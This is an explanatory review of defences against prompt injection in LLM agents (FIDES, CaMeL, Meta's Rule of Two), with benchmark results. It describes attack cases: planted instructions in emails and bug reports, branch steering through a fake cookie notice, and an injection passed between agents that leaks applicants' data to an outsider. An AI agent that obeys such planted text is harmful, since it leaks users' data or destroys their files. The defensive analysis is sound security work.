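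Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. AgentDojo pairs each task with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES without label checks, and none on either with them. But they had labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could come from a field labelled as trusted. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right.

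The next table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setup | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

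Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES has a task completion rate 8 points higher than an ordinary agent under the same checks. That is a fair comparison of two secure designs, but switching from an unprotected agent to FIDES lowers the rate by 34 points. About 24 of those points are lost because GPT-4o has trouble with variables, not because of the checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, this gap shrank to 6.3 points when FIDES ran without checks.

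CaMeL's results vary more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published result with GPT-4o, in which it completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. In the paper's own run, GPT-4o completed 83.0% without a defence. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL with adapted code and also found no successful attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Its authors had an interest in that comparison, and adapting code to a new test can reduce its performance.

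Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent delegates professional tasks to specialised agents. CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so these losses come from separating the planner from the data. Strict policies would probably add to them.

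Bhagwatkar and colleagues object that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to show which defence is better. They built a simple filter that uses a model to remove suspicious text from whatever a tool returns. The filter also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of the tasks. Judged only by AgentDojo scores, the filter is better than both CaMeL and FIDES. With no added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of the test.

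The reason to use labels is therefore their resistance to adaptive attacks, rather than a score of zero. These attacks have beaten many filters and classifiers, but they can't change the label on an email from a stranger.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simpler rule that needs no labels on individual texts. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

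- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers an agent that deletes files, because its third property includes making changes.

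To follow the rule, Alice could let an agent read only files from people she trusts, or keep her private folders disconnected while it sorts her downloads. Or she could let it read everything but personally approve every message it sends and every change it makes.

A developer can apply the rule to a design on paper, without writing labels for every tool. But the rule is coarse, because one stranger's email makes the whole session untrusted, whereas FIDES can put the email in a variable and continue. Many useful file assistants need all three properties, so under the rule they still have to ask people for approval. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

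Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But the web text would still be in the prompt, so a planted instruction could lead the agent to damage any internal files it can change.

### Who writes the labels?

Some labels are easy to derive. Software can identify an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it since. Companies could also reuse the sensitivity labels on their office documents, but those only cover how secret a document is, not whether its contents can be trusted.

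Trust is harder to judge. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company worked with GitHub to label files and issues (bug reports and requests) from private repositories as private and trusted, and those from public ones as public and untrusted. This is a sensible first approximation, but a private repository can contain a README that an employee copied from the internet. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier has scanned it. That would save work, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier.

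If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the secrecy check in Microsoft's version of FIDES won't by itself stop the agent from publishing them, because the output of an unlabelled tool counts as public by default. Microsoft's sources differ on whether that output is also trusted. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says it is, while Microsoft's documentation says it is untrusted, which is safer against planted instructions.

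Agents that use a shell or a screen are even harder to restrict. An email tool has a clear purpose and a recipient that a policy can check. But a click might close a window or delete a folder, depending on what is under the pointer, and a shell command can start a program that reads hundreds of files.

### When may a secret be released?

People share confidential files on purpose, so a system that blocked every release would prevent sharing they intend. Under a sample Microsoft policy for Teams, the software sends a message if only trusted data influenced the decision to send it, even if some recipients are not on the text's list of permitted readers. If untrusted data influenced the decision, the software sends the message automatically only when every member of the channel is already allowed to read the text. Otherwise, it asks the user whether to send the message and names the people who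 would gain access to the text.

An attacker's text therefore can't trigger a release by itself. The policy is weaker against the model's own mistakes, because it doesn't check whether a model acting on trusted data has understood the user. If Alice asks the model to send the contract to the legal team and it picks the wrong channel, the policy allows the release.

Labels can prevent some accidental leaks, though. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures, has also emailed Alex and is curious about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. This is inconvenient if the reply contains no figures, but the software can't detect that.

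### When the file has to decide the next step

Some requests make sense only if the agent follows a file, such as "pay the bill in this folder" or "do what is on my to-do list". Costa and colleagues found that the next action depends on the data in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but in only 5% of its office tasks. Reading a bill makes the agent's prompt untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues describe most of these failures as intended, which is correct for security but leaves the user's bill unpaid.

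Restricted answers help when the developer can list the possible next steps in advance. For example, the isolated model might choose between "schedule a meeting" and "forward the email". Costa and colleagues didn't test this feature, so their results don't show how many more tasks the system could complete with it.

The planner can also prepare for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, for events such as a pop-up window or a failed click, and roughly half of each program never ran. The paper reports that the system retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same 109 tasks, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, a single attempt succeeded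 28% of the time.

The approach needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES did about as well but needed 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

### Harm through a permitted action

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may still be able to choose among the steps already in it, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. To defend against this, the researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but versions of the attack got past both.

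An attacker could get a file deleted without changing the agent's plan. Suppose Alice asks an agent to delete her draft contract if the signed version has arrived. A stranger sends a document that looks like it, the quarantined model reports that the signed version has arrived, and the agent deletes the draft. A policy could forbid deletions based on untrusted data, but then the agent couldn't delete the draft when the real contract came by email.

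An attacker can also corrupt the content of an answer without affecting any action. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain an instruction to return an empty summary. Planted false facts would also reach Alice's answer, though the software could mark the answer as untrusted.

### Labels that get lost between agents and sessions

CaMeL protects one agent during one request. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants from a database. The lead agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but it included the summary in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything from the lead agent as a trusted request, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

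One defense gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and uses software to keep anything derived from a tool out of the instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average rate of successful attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channels. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

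A similar gap appears when an agent saves text and reads it later. If the agent saves a summary of a stranger's email on Monday and opens it on Tuesday, the summary may look like Alice's own file. *SPA* (2026) presents a system that keeps the labels attached to what an agent saves, so they still apply to later requests. An LLM-mediated file system needs this because its main job is to store and retrieve text. The Rule of Two has the same weakness if an agent starts a new session but opens files from the old one.

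### Use in products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. In its main example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker submits a report containing an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user.

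GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental support, which users must switch on. It enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's own server, but not yet for every tool or for other companies' servers. In its announcements, Microsoft doesn't report how often the checks interrupt people or block legitimate work in either product.
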